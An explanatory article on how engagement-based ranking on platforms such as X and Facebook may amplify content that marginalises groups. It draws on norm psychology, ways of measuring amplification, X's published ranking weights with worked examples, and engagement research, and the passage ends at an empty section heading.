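# Algorithmic amplification of social norms: how ranked feeds spread content that marginalises groups

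## What a social norm is, and what ranking could do to it

Social media platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X (Twitter until July 2023) carry far more posts than anyone could read, so software called a ranking system, or recommender system, chooses which posts each user sees and in what order. The resulting list is the user's feed. Most ranking systems rely on engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Posts that rank highly get extra exposure, which researchers call algorithmic amplification.

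Social norms are the informal rules that people in a group follow because they believe others follow and approve of them. If amplification fills a feed with posts that insult a minority or treat excluding it as normal, users may overestimate how common and accepted such views are, and some may start to act on that belief.

### Norms as beliefs about other people

Littering is a good everyday example, partly because psychologists have studied it closely. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) describe an experiment they ran in a hospital parking garage. On some occasions they covered the floor with handbills, sweet wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups, and on others they cleaned it. They tucked a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car, provided no bins, and watched 139 returning visitors from a hiding place. When the garage was littered,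 41% dropped the handbill on the floor, compared with 11% when it was clean.

The psychologists explain the gap by distinguishing two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what people believe others commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they believe others approve or disapprove of. The visitors had no reason to think that society had become more approving of litter, so the injunctive norm presumably did not change. The mess on the floor changed the descriptive norm, which was enough to change behaviour. Drawing visitors' attention to littering widened the gap. When an accomplice walked past and dropped a handbill in plain view, 54% of visitors littered in the littered garage and 6% in the clean one. When the accomplice just walked by, the figures were 32% and 14%.

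Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives a stricter definition with similar ingredients. Take a rule R ("don't drop litter"), a type of situation S (holding rubbish in a public place) and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies to S, and prefers to follow it on two conditions. These people must believe that enough others follow the rule (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). For some people, the normative expectation matters only if others might punish or reward them. A driver who would take the handbill home whatever anyone else did or thought is following a habit or a moral conviction rather than a social norm.

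Empirical expectations roughly correspond to descriptive norms, and normative expectations to injunctive ones. Bicchieri adds that people follow a norm on the condition that they hold these beliefs about others. The definition does not require the beliefs to be true. People also differ in how many others count as "enough", and a person's conduct depends on whether she believes her own threshold has been reached.

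A ranking system could change these beliefs because it selects much of what users see other people doing. Suppose the members of an online community share a rule against mocking people for their religion, and most prefer to follow it as long as others do. On Bicchieri's definition both expectations are necessary, so the rule can weaken once people believe that others have stopped following it, even if they still think others disapprove of mockery. A new norm of exclusion is harder to establish because people must believe both that others exclude and that others expect them to do the same. A skewed feed should therefore weaken a protective norm more easily than it creates a hostile one.

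Like counts could help with the harder task, since they look like approval. But engagement also includes angry replies, so a cruel joke may have high engagement because many people objected to it.

How much exposure it would take is an open question even for litter. In a second experiment, on an amusement park path, Cialdini and colleagues found that 18% of visitors littered when the path was clean, 10% when a single handbill lay on it, and around 40% when it was heavily littered. They had predicted the drop from 18% to 10%, reasoning that one piece of litter draws attention to how clean everything else is, but the drop was small enough to be chance. FORRT's open textbook chapter *Social Norms* reports that a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues confirmed that the state of the surroundings matters, but found that even one piece of litter can lead people to litter more. It is just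 as unclear whether a single bigoted post in a civil feed strengthens or weakens the norm against bigotry.

### When a whole group is wrong about itself

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but think that most of the others accept it. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) recounts an early case from Daniel Katz, who surveyed American college students for a dissertation around 1930. Most white fraternity members told Katz that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they believed that most other members did. Most of them also consistently voted to keep minorities out.

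The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives a clearer example from a 1972 study, in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. In the garage, the equivalent would be drivers who all dislike the mess but who each see it on the floor and conclude that nobody else minds.

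Miller describes two ways groups get into this state. In a large group, nobody can observe everyone, so people judge from a sample, and the loudest members are often the most extreme. In a small group, people see everyone but misread them. For example, someone who hears a sexist joke may be afraid of making a scene and signal disapproval so faintly that the others mistake it for amusement. Social media mostly raises the sampling problem, and a ranking system that favours provocative posts could make the sample less representative.

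The misreading can then reinforce itself. People who think they are outnumbered keep quiet or go along, which others take as further evidence of the supposed norm. Sometimes they eventually adopt the view they had wrongly attributed to the majority, and the norm becomes real. At other times they keep professing the view without believing it and feel alienated from the group.

These effects don't have to work against minorities. Miller also cites a study from Vassar, a liberal American college, where students overestimated how liberal their peers were because the most liberal people on campus were the most vocal. A feed that over-represented tolerant posts could similarly lead users to overestimate how tolerant other people are.

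### Which posts count as marginalising

Marginalising content means posts that demean a social group or treat its exclusion as ordinary. Some of it is illegal. For example, a post urging people to burn down a Roma family's house would be a crime in many countries. Much more of it is legal, such as a joke that assumes women are stupid or a post that takes for granted that nobody would want Roma neighbours.

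In May 2022, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted a recommendation on combating hate speech. The Council's *Combat Hate Speech* describes a broad definition, which includes expression that promotes or justifies discrimination as well as incitement to violence. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe proposes comprehensive framework to combat hate speech* reports that the Council asks its 46 member states to separate speech that criminal law should punish, speech that belongs under civil or administrative law, and speech that is offensive or harmful but calls for some other response. Legal but demeaning posts fall into the third category.

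*Hate speech online and the approach of the Council of Europe* (Crnić-Grotić and Maslo-Čerkić, 2023) points out that there is no universally accepted legal definition of hate speech, and people still disagree about what is hateful. Whether an argument for tighter immigration rules counts as a justification of discrimination depends on the argument and on who is reading it. Jokes are harder to classify, because the same words can be affectionate from one person and contemptuous from another. Anyone counting marginalising posts has to decide such cases, and two careful researchers could reach quite different totals.

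Other posts are merely hostile or partisan, like one calling the other party's voters idiots. Such a post may be nasty, but supporting a large political party does not usually make someone part of a marginalised group.

This matters for reading the evidence because many of the best studies measure general or partisan hostility. Milli and colleagues, who compared ranked and unranked tweets for 806 Twitter users, asked whether political tweets expressed animosity towards the reader's political out-group. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) scored posts on X with an automatic toxicity classifier, which could flag an abusive post about a football referee but might miss a politely worded case for refusing to hire Muslims. It also counted "polarizing" posts, which set groups against each other in a moral conflict,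 but pooled political, religious, sexual and racial conflicts into a single figure.

Such results carry over only in part to marginalising content. Milli and colleagues contrast their findings with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which defined in-groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by what users said they wanted showed them less in-group content than ranking by engagement did. Milli and colleagues looked at political groups and found instead that ranking by stated wishes cut posts from the out-group. They suggest that political out-groups may differ from other social out-groups in this respect. Findings about hostility towards Republicans are at best a rough guide to hostility towards Black people.

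### Amplification compared with what?

The usual measure of amplification is a ratio:

amplification ratio = share of a kind of post in the ranked feed ÷ its share in a baseline feed

A ratio of 1 means no amplification. Many studies subtract 1 and give a percentage, so a ratio of 1.5 becomes +50%. A large percentage can mean very few extra posts if the content is rare. Morosini and colleagues, for instance, found that toxic posts made up 3.9% of the baseline feed on X and were amplified by 39.2%, which puts their share of the ranked feed at about 5.4%. Political posts were amplified by 14.2% but made up 38% of the baseline feed, so ranking added over five political posts per hundred and only about one and a half toxic ones.

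The choice of baseline makes an even bigger difference. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture II*, argues that the concept of amplification is hard to pin down for this very reason: it presupposes a baseline, and it is not obvious what that should be. Suppose 6 of every 100 posts in someone's ranked feed demean a social group. With invented but reasonable numbers for the alternatives, the same feed gives three different answers:

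| Baseline | Demeaning posts per 100 | Ratio | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of everything on the platform | 2 | 3 | +200% |
| Newest posts from accounts the user follows | 4 | 1.5 | +50% |
| Ranked feed of a typical user | 6 | 1 | 0% |

The baseline in the middle row is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. It is the most common choice, and a sensible one, since users can switch to it on some platforms. But it isn't neutral. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) explains that a chronological feed gives accounts attention in proportion to how much they post, so someone who posts fifty times a day takes up fifty times the space of someone who posts once. X's ranked feed also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so Morosini and colleagues say that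 their ratio measures the whole effect of switching feeds, not the effect of ranking alone.

Other studies measure amplification against different baselines. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compares what left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts saw with what politically balanced test accounts saw. If X promoted a kind of post equally to everyone, this comparison would show no amplification. *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (2022) uses the median user as its baseline, so half of users count as amplified by definition. This can show which users get more attention than others, but not whether ranking increased the total.

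Measured amplification can also depend on whether a study counts posts or people. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) introduced the ratio in terms of reach, the number of users who encounter at least one post from a given set. If two accounts each reach 10 people in a chronological feed and 15 in a ranked one, each is amplified by 50%. But if they have the same 10 readers in the chronological feed and no readers in common in the ranked one, their combined reach rises from 10 to 30, an amplification of 200%. The study found a similar discrepancy in real data. Parties differed in amplification when it pooled each party's tweets, but it found no association between individual politicians' amplification and their party.

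Finally, the baseline can change. Milli and colleagues note that ranking influences whom people follow and what they write, which in turn affects the chronological feed. In the example above, suppose users learn over the years that demeaning jokes do well, and such posts rise from 6 to 7.5 per hundred in the ranked feed and from 4 to 5 in the chronological one. The ratio is still 1.5, although users see more of these posts in both feeds.

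### Four links, and a separate claim about speed

The claim that ranking changes norms at the expense of marginalised groups is really a chain of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Ranking raises exposure to marginalising content. Showing this takes a comparison between a ranked feed and a stated baseline.
2. Exposure shifts perceived norms. Here researchers have to ask people what they think others do and approve of, and ideally check the answers against the truth.
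3. Perceived norms change what people post. The evidence has to be about behaviour, and it has to rule out the possibility that people who already post such things simply assume that others agree.
4. The change reaches life offline, in how people treat colleagues, neighbours or strangers.

Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. People may see a lot of bigotry in their feeds and decide that the platform attracts bigots, without changing their view of the wider public. Miller notes that an unrepresentative sample misleads only people who don't recognise it as unrepresentative or who correct for it too little. People may also misjudge the norm but behave as before, because their behaviour never depended on what others do. The step offline is doubtful because Bicchieri's definition ties every norm to a type of situation, and someone can treat a comment thread and an office kitchen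 as different situations with different rules.

The littering experiments also leave a link untested, because Cialdini and colleagues did not measure what visitors believed. They controlled the litter on the floor, recorded what visitors did with their handbills, and inferred the beliefs from that behaviour. Research on social media has gaps too. The social psychologist William Brady, writing in The Conversation, says that some studies clearly show platforms amplifying moral and emotional content, but describes the effect on offline polarisation as "hotly contested", with one experiment finding that Meta's feed increases it and another finding no such increase.

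The amplification ratio cannot test the common claim that norms spread faster through ranked feeds than offline, because it does not measure time. Testing that claim would require tracking a norm over time on a platform and a comparable norm elsewhere. Studies of how quickly posts travel, such as *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which deals with false posts on X, address a narrower question, because a post can reach a million people in a day without changing what any of them believes about the others. Norms can also change quickly offline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research in which new norms formed quickly among complete strangers and old ones collapsed abruptly.

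## How a ranking system decides what a feed shows

Whether ranking gives marginalising posts extra exposure depends on how a platform picks posts. X is the easiest platform to examine because it has published much of its code, whereas YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook keep theirs private, as the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) notes. Twitter released part of its code on 31 March 2023. X released code for a rebuilt system on 20 January 2026, extended it on 15 May and added far more on 13 August, including the numbers that set how much each kind of reaction counts.

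X assembles its default feed, "For You", when the user opens or refreshes it. The software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, removes some, and predicts how the user would react to each of the rest. It then combines the predictions for each post into a score, adjusts the scores, and shows the top few dozen posts. The published scoring formula has no term for insults, so an insulting post's rank depends on the predicted reactions to it.

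### Gathering candidates and removing some

X's For You feed draws candidate posts from two main sources, according to the documentation for its code, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). One, called Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. The other, part of a system called Phoenix, searches posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

Phoenix searches with a "two-tower" model. One neural network turns the user's details and past engagement into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network does the same for every post. To compare a user with a post, the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. With lists of two numbers, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a post at (0.8, 0.2) get 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while the same user and a post at (0.1, 0.9) get 0.18. The software would retrieve the first post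 and probably not the second. Real embeddings are much longer, with 256 numbers in a small demonstration model that X released in May.

This second source matters for norms because it brings in people the user never chose to hear from. Someone who often replies to posts about immigration may start to see more of them from strangers, some far more hostile than anything her own contacts write. Twitter already did something similar in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) estimated that, for a user who followed many people, about half the candidate posts came from followed accounts. Users who followed few accounts could run out of such posts, and Twitter then filled the gap with posts from across the platform.

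The software then removes duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts and posts she has already seen. It also removes posts that contain keywords she has muted or come from accounts she has blocked or muted. After ranking the remaining posts, it filters out any that have been deleted or that contain spam, violence or gore.

The August release showed more of this second pass. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press account of the code, X labels posts for abuse, incitement to hatred, violent speech and many other things. Some labels stop X from recommending a post to people who don't follow the author, though followers can still see it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the same code, counts 26 checks that apply only when the user doesn't follow the author.

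These filters could keep an openly hateful post away from most users if X's classifiers detect it. They are less likely to stop a demeaning joke that breaks no law. If no label applies, the system ranks the joke by its score, like any other post.

### Predicting what one reader will do

According to the newsletter helloai, X's 2023 system relied on hundreds of features that engineers designed by hand. X says it has since eliminated all of them. A single transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, now does most of the ranking. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released.

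The transformer takes in a record of what the user has liked, replied to and shared, together with the candidate posts. For each post it estimates the probability of 15 actions:

- eleven that usually count in a post's favour: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking on the post, clicking on the author's profile, watching a video, expanding a photo, sharing, lingering on the post and following the author
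- four that count against it: choosing "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post

That list appears in X's documentation from January and May. By August, the model was making about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the user would spend looking, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

The list has a single entry for replies, whether friendly or angry. The model may well learn which posts a user tends to reply to, but the published formula then counts an expected reply in the post's favour, whatever its tone.

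X also prevents the transformer from comparing candidates with one another. Each post gets its probabilities from the user's history alone, so its score doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch. This is efficient, because the software can store a score and reuse it when the user refreshes. But the tenth post mocking the same minority gets the same score as it would if it were the only one, so any correction for repetition has to come later.

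### Turning predictions into a score

The software multiplies each probability by a weight, which sets how much that action counts, and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The January and May releases left out the weights, but Twitter had published a set earlier. The software vendor PostEverywhere reproduces them from Twitter's April 2023 documentation: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the same figures for negative feedback and reports. Messing, writing within days of the release, valued a reply at 27 reposts rather than 13.5, which would double the weight of replies in the example below.

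In this example, the software is ranking two posts for the same reader. Post A is a pleasant photograph of a street market, and Post B insults the stallholders as a group. The probabilities are invented, and the example leaves out all other actions.

| Action | 2023 weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
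| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.005 | 0.068 | 0.03 | 0.405 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.0005 | −0.037 | 0.003 | −0.222 |
| **Score** | | | **0.09** | | **0.22** |

The reader is more than twice as likely to like post A, and six times as likely to react badly to post B. Post B still scores more than twice as high, almost entirely because of the replies it would attract.

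A small change in the probability of negative feedback can reverse the order of the insult and the photograph. If that probability rises from 0.003 to 0.005 for post B, an increase of two readers in a thousand, its score falls to 0.07 and post A ranks first. The two posts tie at about 0.0047.

The August 2026 weights change the result too. X kept the 2023 values for likes and reposts, but a reply now adds 5 points and "not interested", the nearest equivalent of negative feedback, subtracts 43.2. Antipov also lists −31.2 for blocking the author, −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. Among the common actions, copying a post's link adds the most, at 20 points. With the same four probabilities as before, post A scores 0.063 and post B 0.055, so the photograph now ranks just above the insult. X cut the penalty for negative feedback by about two-fifths, which would have helped post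 B, but it cut the reward for replies by a larger proportion.

The weights have continued to change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on a release from around the start of December 2026, Mick lists weights of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". If replies and reposts still count for 5 and 1, post A would score about 0.078 and post B about 0.026. This example uses only one invented pair of posts, but it suggests that a finding about Twitter's ranking in 2023 may not hold for X's ranking now.

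In August, people divided the size of the negative weight for a report (234) by the weight for a like (0.5) and began to claim that one report cancels out 468 likes. The next day, X added a note to the code explaining that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has already collected. Reports are on average over a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a large weight they would hardly affect the score.

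Because the predictions are personal, the same insult can score high for one user and low for another. Suppose a reader who belongs to the insulted group has a 0.005 probability of choosing "not interested", and a reader outside the group has a 0.003 probability. With all else equal, the 2023 weights give post B a score of 0.07 for the first reader and 0.22 for the second. The ranking would tend to spare the people most likely to object and show the post to people who mind it less. This is consistent with a comment in X's code, reported by Antipov, that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. The effect protects some readers, but it could also leave the remaining audience with fewer objectors and a poorer idea of how many people disapprove.

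### Adjusting for variety, and display

X's software adjusts the scores in several ways before showing any posts. If a post's expected negative reactions outweigh the positive ones, the software compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, so it ranks below every post with a positive total. Under the August weights, this would happen to post B for the reader with a 0.005 probability of choosing "not interested".

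The next adjustments limit any one author's share of the feed. The first post by an author keeps its full score, the second gets 62.5% of its score, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%. These percentages follow from the two settings that Antipov reports, a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25:

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

where n is the number of posts by the same author that already rank higher. A chronological feed has no such brake on people who post constantly.

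X multiplies the score of each post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that the same discount applies to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. X also helps newcomers. In August, it could lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. According to Mick, authors with up to 50,000 followers now qualify.

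In July 2026 X adjusted its ranking to boost posts between people who follow each other (Moon, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, 2026). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that the old ranking had made the reply section feel "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize" (Ammon News, *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground*, 2026). In the August code, the boost raises the weight of an expected reply from 5 to 20 for original posts from mutual followers.

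Whether this makes the feed friendlier depends on what the friends write. If posts A and B both come from mutual followers, their scores rise to 0.14 and 0.51, and B, the insult, again ranks far ahead. Insults from friends may also affect norms more than insults from strangers, since a norm depends on what people believe about their own group.

A final reordering step limits repetition. From roughly the top 150 posts, the software looks for a set that scores well but whose posts aren't too similar, so ten versions of the same joke could start to count against each other here. The setting that balances score against variety is 0.65, where 1 would mean that only the score matters, so similar posts might still get through if they score highly enough.

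The software then selects 50 posts and shows 35, so it has spares if the last filters remove any. It may reorder them again so that advertisements don't appear next to posts that would embarrass the advertiser. X also uses sixth place for suggestions of accounts to follow. The user therefore sees posts in nearly, but not exactly, the order of their scores.

### Facebook's weights, and feeds built on viewing time

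Facebook valued conversation this highly before Twitter did. In January 2018 it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". According to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, a like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how close the people interacting were.

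When Twitter published its formula in 2023, the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen called it "very similar" to Facebook's, in a post that Messing quotes. The two formulas gave comments similar weight, with a substantial comment worth 30 likes on Facebook and a reply worth 27 on Twitter. In August 2026, a reply on X was worth 10 likes.

The Washington Post reported in 2021, also from internal documents, that Facebook had once counted an angry-face reaction as five likes but had cut its value to zero by September 2020. The reaction gives some indication of the reader's mood, and Facebook could stop rewarding it without changing the value of other reactions. Doing the same for angry comments is harder because software first has to identify which comments are angry.

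Short-video feeds such as TikTok's show one video at a time and can measure how long the viewer stays, so they collect information from every video, even if the viewer never presses a button. They also don't need the viewer to follow any accounts. A new user can watch for a few minutes and get a feed that already reflects what held her attention. Most of the people in it may be strangers, and she has no particular reason to think they are typical of her own community.

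Viewing time is an even more ambiguous signal than a reply, because people slow down to look at a car crash without wanting to see more of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University made this point in an analysis of Twitter's 2023 code, which did not appear to predict whether a user would pause on a tweet. The institute approved of this omission because ranking by such involuntary signals tends to promote trashy content that people can't help looking at but would never choose to share.

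X has since moved in that direction. Its August weights give 0.004 points for each second the model expects a user to spend on a post. Ten seconds would add 0.04, raising post B from 0.055 to 0.095 and putting it back above post A if readers only glance at the photograph. This arithmetic is rough because the model may rescale its estimates before using them. In October 2026 Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, although IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) describes the effect on users' feeds as uncertain.

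Some recent changes could work against provocation. Mick reports that X now labels posts that appear to push people into replying, sharing or clicking, and that X says these posts earn no points for the replies they are likely to get. If post B received that label, it would lose all its reply points and its score would turn negative. However, the label might miss insults, which can draw replies without asking for them. The code also contains a 70% cut for strangers' posts that attract more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or unusually many link clicks. X calls this "negativity" and has left it switched off.

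### What the published code leaves out

Outside experts have been sceptical of each release. A critic quoted by Fortune (2023) dismissed Twitter's as "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo" (GitHub is the site where programmers share code). Messing thought the code was authentic but heavily redacted. It lacked the trained models, the data and much of the material on safety. Twitter had also just raised the price of large-scale data access to about $500,000 a year, so researchers could no longer afford to check what the code did.

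The January 2026 release was tidier but in some ways less informative. It included no weights, training data or trained model, and PPC Land found no code for choosing advertisements, which Musk had promised to include. Musk had also promised a new release every four weeks, but the first update listed in X's documentation came almost four months later, in May. It added a small trained model that outsiders could run, but still no weights.

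Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argues in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that any bias is now in the trained model, where nobody can find it by reading the code. If hostile posts have always drawn more reactions, the model can learn to rank them higher without any programmer writing a rule to do so.

Wiedemann contrasts this with earlier versions, describing them as openly revealing a preference for Musk's posts. That may overstate what the old code showed. Messing found that it labelled tweets by Musk and by prominent Democrats and Republicans, but interpreted the labels as a way to measure how changes to the system affected those accounts. Other reporting had suggested that the system boosted Musk's posts, but the labels alone don't prove that it did.

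The August release addressed part of the criticism. It included the weights, the filters and the code that X uses to train and run Phoenix, which made the published codebase 10 to 15 times larger. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, telling TechCrunch that outsiders could even run some of the systems themselves. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that Coleman wants people to audit and criticise the ranking code.

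X has still not released the trained model that ranks the live feed, or the records of user behaviour it was trained on. For experiments, it supplies synthetic data and scaled-down configurations. An outsider can therefore look up the weight of a reply, but not the probability the live model assigns to a given user replying to an insult. Without those probabilities, nobody can calculate real scores for posts A and B or determine from the published weights whether X amplifies marginalising content.

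It is also hard to confirm that X runs the code it published. *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (TechNews, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk promised to open the whole codebase and let third parties check that the live system matches it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, pointed out that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. For example, Mick could trace almost every step by which the new labels on reply-seeking posts remove those posts' reply points, but the public code lacks the last switch, inside the ranking itself, which Mick guesses is on.

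## Why hostile and moralising posts score well

X's code shows how many points an expected reply adds to a post, but not which kinds of posts get replies. Research on engagement gives a partial answer. On several platforms, posts that blame or attack someone tend to draw more reactions than posts that praise, so a feed that scores posts by predicted reactions ranks them higher.

### Reacting to a post and wanting more of it

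The posts people say a good feed should contain are not always the ones they react to. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed should prioritise. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked the posts in users' feeds according to values the users chose, and the new order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based one. Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's ranking picked for them.

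Engagement may show what holds people's attention, but it is poor evidence of what they approve of, which is what injunctive norms concern. This is true even though people may exaggerate their taste for worthy posts when a researcher asks.

The social psychologist William Brady and colleagues offer an explanation for why people pay attention to posts they do not approve of. They argue that people are especially attentive to information that is prestigious, comes from their own group, concerns right and wrong, or carries emotion. In a small community this is a sensible way to learn, since it helps people notice what successful neighbours do and who is cheating. A ranking system trained on engagement picks up the same bias from users' behaviour and shows them more of the content that triggers it. A platform with millions of users can find a new scandal every time someone opens the app, far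 more often than a village would produce one.

This account doesn't by itself explain why hostility would do better than kindness, since praise for a brave nurse is also moral and emotional. The evidence on that question comes from counting reactions to posts.

### Blame draws more reactions than praise

In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words referring to the other political side, such as the names of its politicians. On average, a post's odds of being shared were about 67% higher for each such word it contained. The estimates ranged from 29% for conservative news outlets on Twitter to 180% for Republican members of Congress on Twitter. For words that were both moral and emotional, the increase was only about 5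 to 17%.

Each word about the opposing political side more than tripled the angry-face reactions to liberal outlets' Facebook posts and raised those to conservative outlets' posts by 83%. Words about the account's own side predicted "love" reactions instead.

However, counting words doesn't separate insults from news reports. One of the most shared posts from liberal outlets only announced that President Trump had been impeached, which counts as out-group language because it names him. Facebook and Twitter were also ranking these posts, so some may have got more shares because the software showed them to more people. The out-groups studied were political parties, and the platforms have since changed a great deal.

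Park, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, collected almost 400,000 YouTube videos that 7 Korean and 16 American news channels posted in 2024. They trained software to judge from each video's title and thumbnail whether it condemned someone, praised someone, showed suffering or was neutral. They then compared engagement across these categories, allowing for channel, video length, month and day of the week.

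| Condemning videos compared with others | Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +4% | +94% |
| Likes | +16% | +128% |
| Comments | +73% | +204% |

These estimates are upper bounds, because they compare a video that the software gives a 100% probability of being condemning with one that it gives 0%. Still, the effect is larger for reactions that take more effort, and Facebook and X have rewarded comments most. Praise, by contrast, reduced comments by about 61% in Korea and 16% in the United States. Videos about suffering drew about 31% fewer comments in Korea and 42% fewer in the United States. A ranking that rewards comments would therefore tend to favour a video blaming a group over one about the group's suffering.

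The study didn't account for the topic of the video, though, and the topics with the most condemnation included Trump's hush-money trial and a Korean murder case. People might comment on a murder trial even if the channel gives the video a sober title. The targets were also largely politicians and criminal suspects, so the figures are weak evidence about contempt for minorities. The study measured the kind of data a ranking system uses, but didn't observe what YouTube recommended.

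### What X boosted in autumn 2024

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the ranking itself in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a survey about the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic human values, which include caring, tradition and hedonism. They also installed a browser extension that recorded their For You feed and their Following feed, which holds posts from accounts they follow.

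A language model trained on human judgements scored the posts for the same 19 values. The researchers then worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You. Posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition got the largest boosts. The ranking demoted posts about caring for others and being dependable. It also demoted, to a lesser extent, posts about universal concern, which in Schwartz's theory means equality and justice for everyone.

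Next, the researchers used a rank correlation to compare these boosts with what each user valued. The correlation is 1 if the feed boosts values in exactly the order the user ranks them, −1 if the order is reversed, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average was 0.30 for posts in the Following feed, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. For the boosts, it was −0.15. On average, X picked posts that fitted its users' values somewhat less well than an even-handed selection from the same accounts would have.

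The results differed by party:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X boosted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values X boosted, in a second study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The mismatch for Democrats is modest but replicated in the second study. For Republicans, the correlation is close to zero and changed sign, which suggests that X's ranking was roughly unrelated to their values rather than opposed to them.

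Epstein and colleagues think replies explain the pattern. When a Democrat argues with a post that offends her, the system predicts that she will reply to similar posts. It gives a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like, so it shows her more such posts, and she argues with those too. This loop affects Republicans less because the posts they reply to fit their values slightly better.

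The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers tracked what participants did for 24 hours after collecting their feeds, and recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. If that percentage refers to the same 961 events, the reply finding is based on about 65 replies. The study didn't follow anyone long enough to observe the feedback loop, and its figure for the value of a reply comes from Twitter's 2023 code.

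Popularity may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the party gap. Posts that were popular across X expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so a system that favoured popular posts would have suited Republicans better even if Democrats had not replied in anger. Epstein told Gault (2026) for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that more research was needed to find the cause.

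Some of the coverage overstated the findings. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. The table shows otherwise for likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies. The word "ragebait" in the headlines is also a stretch, since the study measured values rather than anger. Posts that praise tradition or urge care for refugees can be either polite or vicious.

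Participants overestimated how well the feed matched their values. Democrats' guesses averaged 0.03 and Republicans' 0.16. This made it hard for them to correct for the feed's skew when judging what others think.

### X's answer to the study

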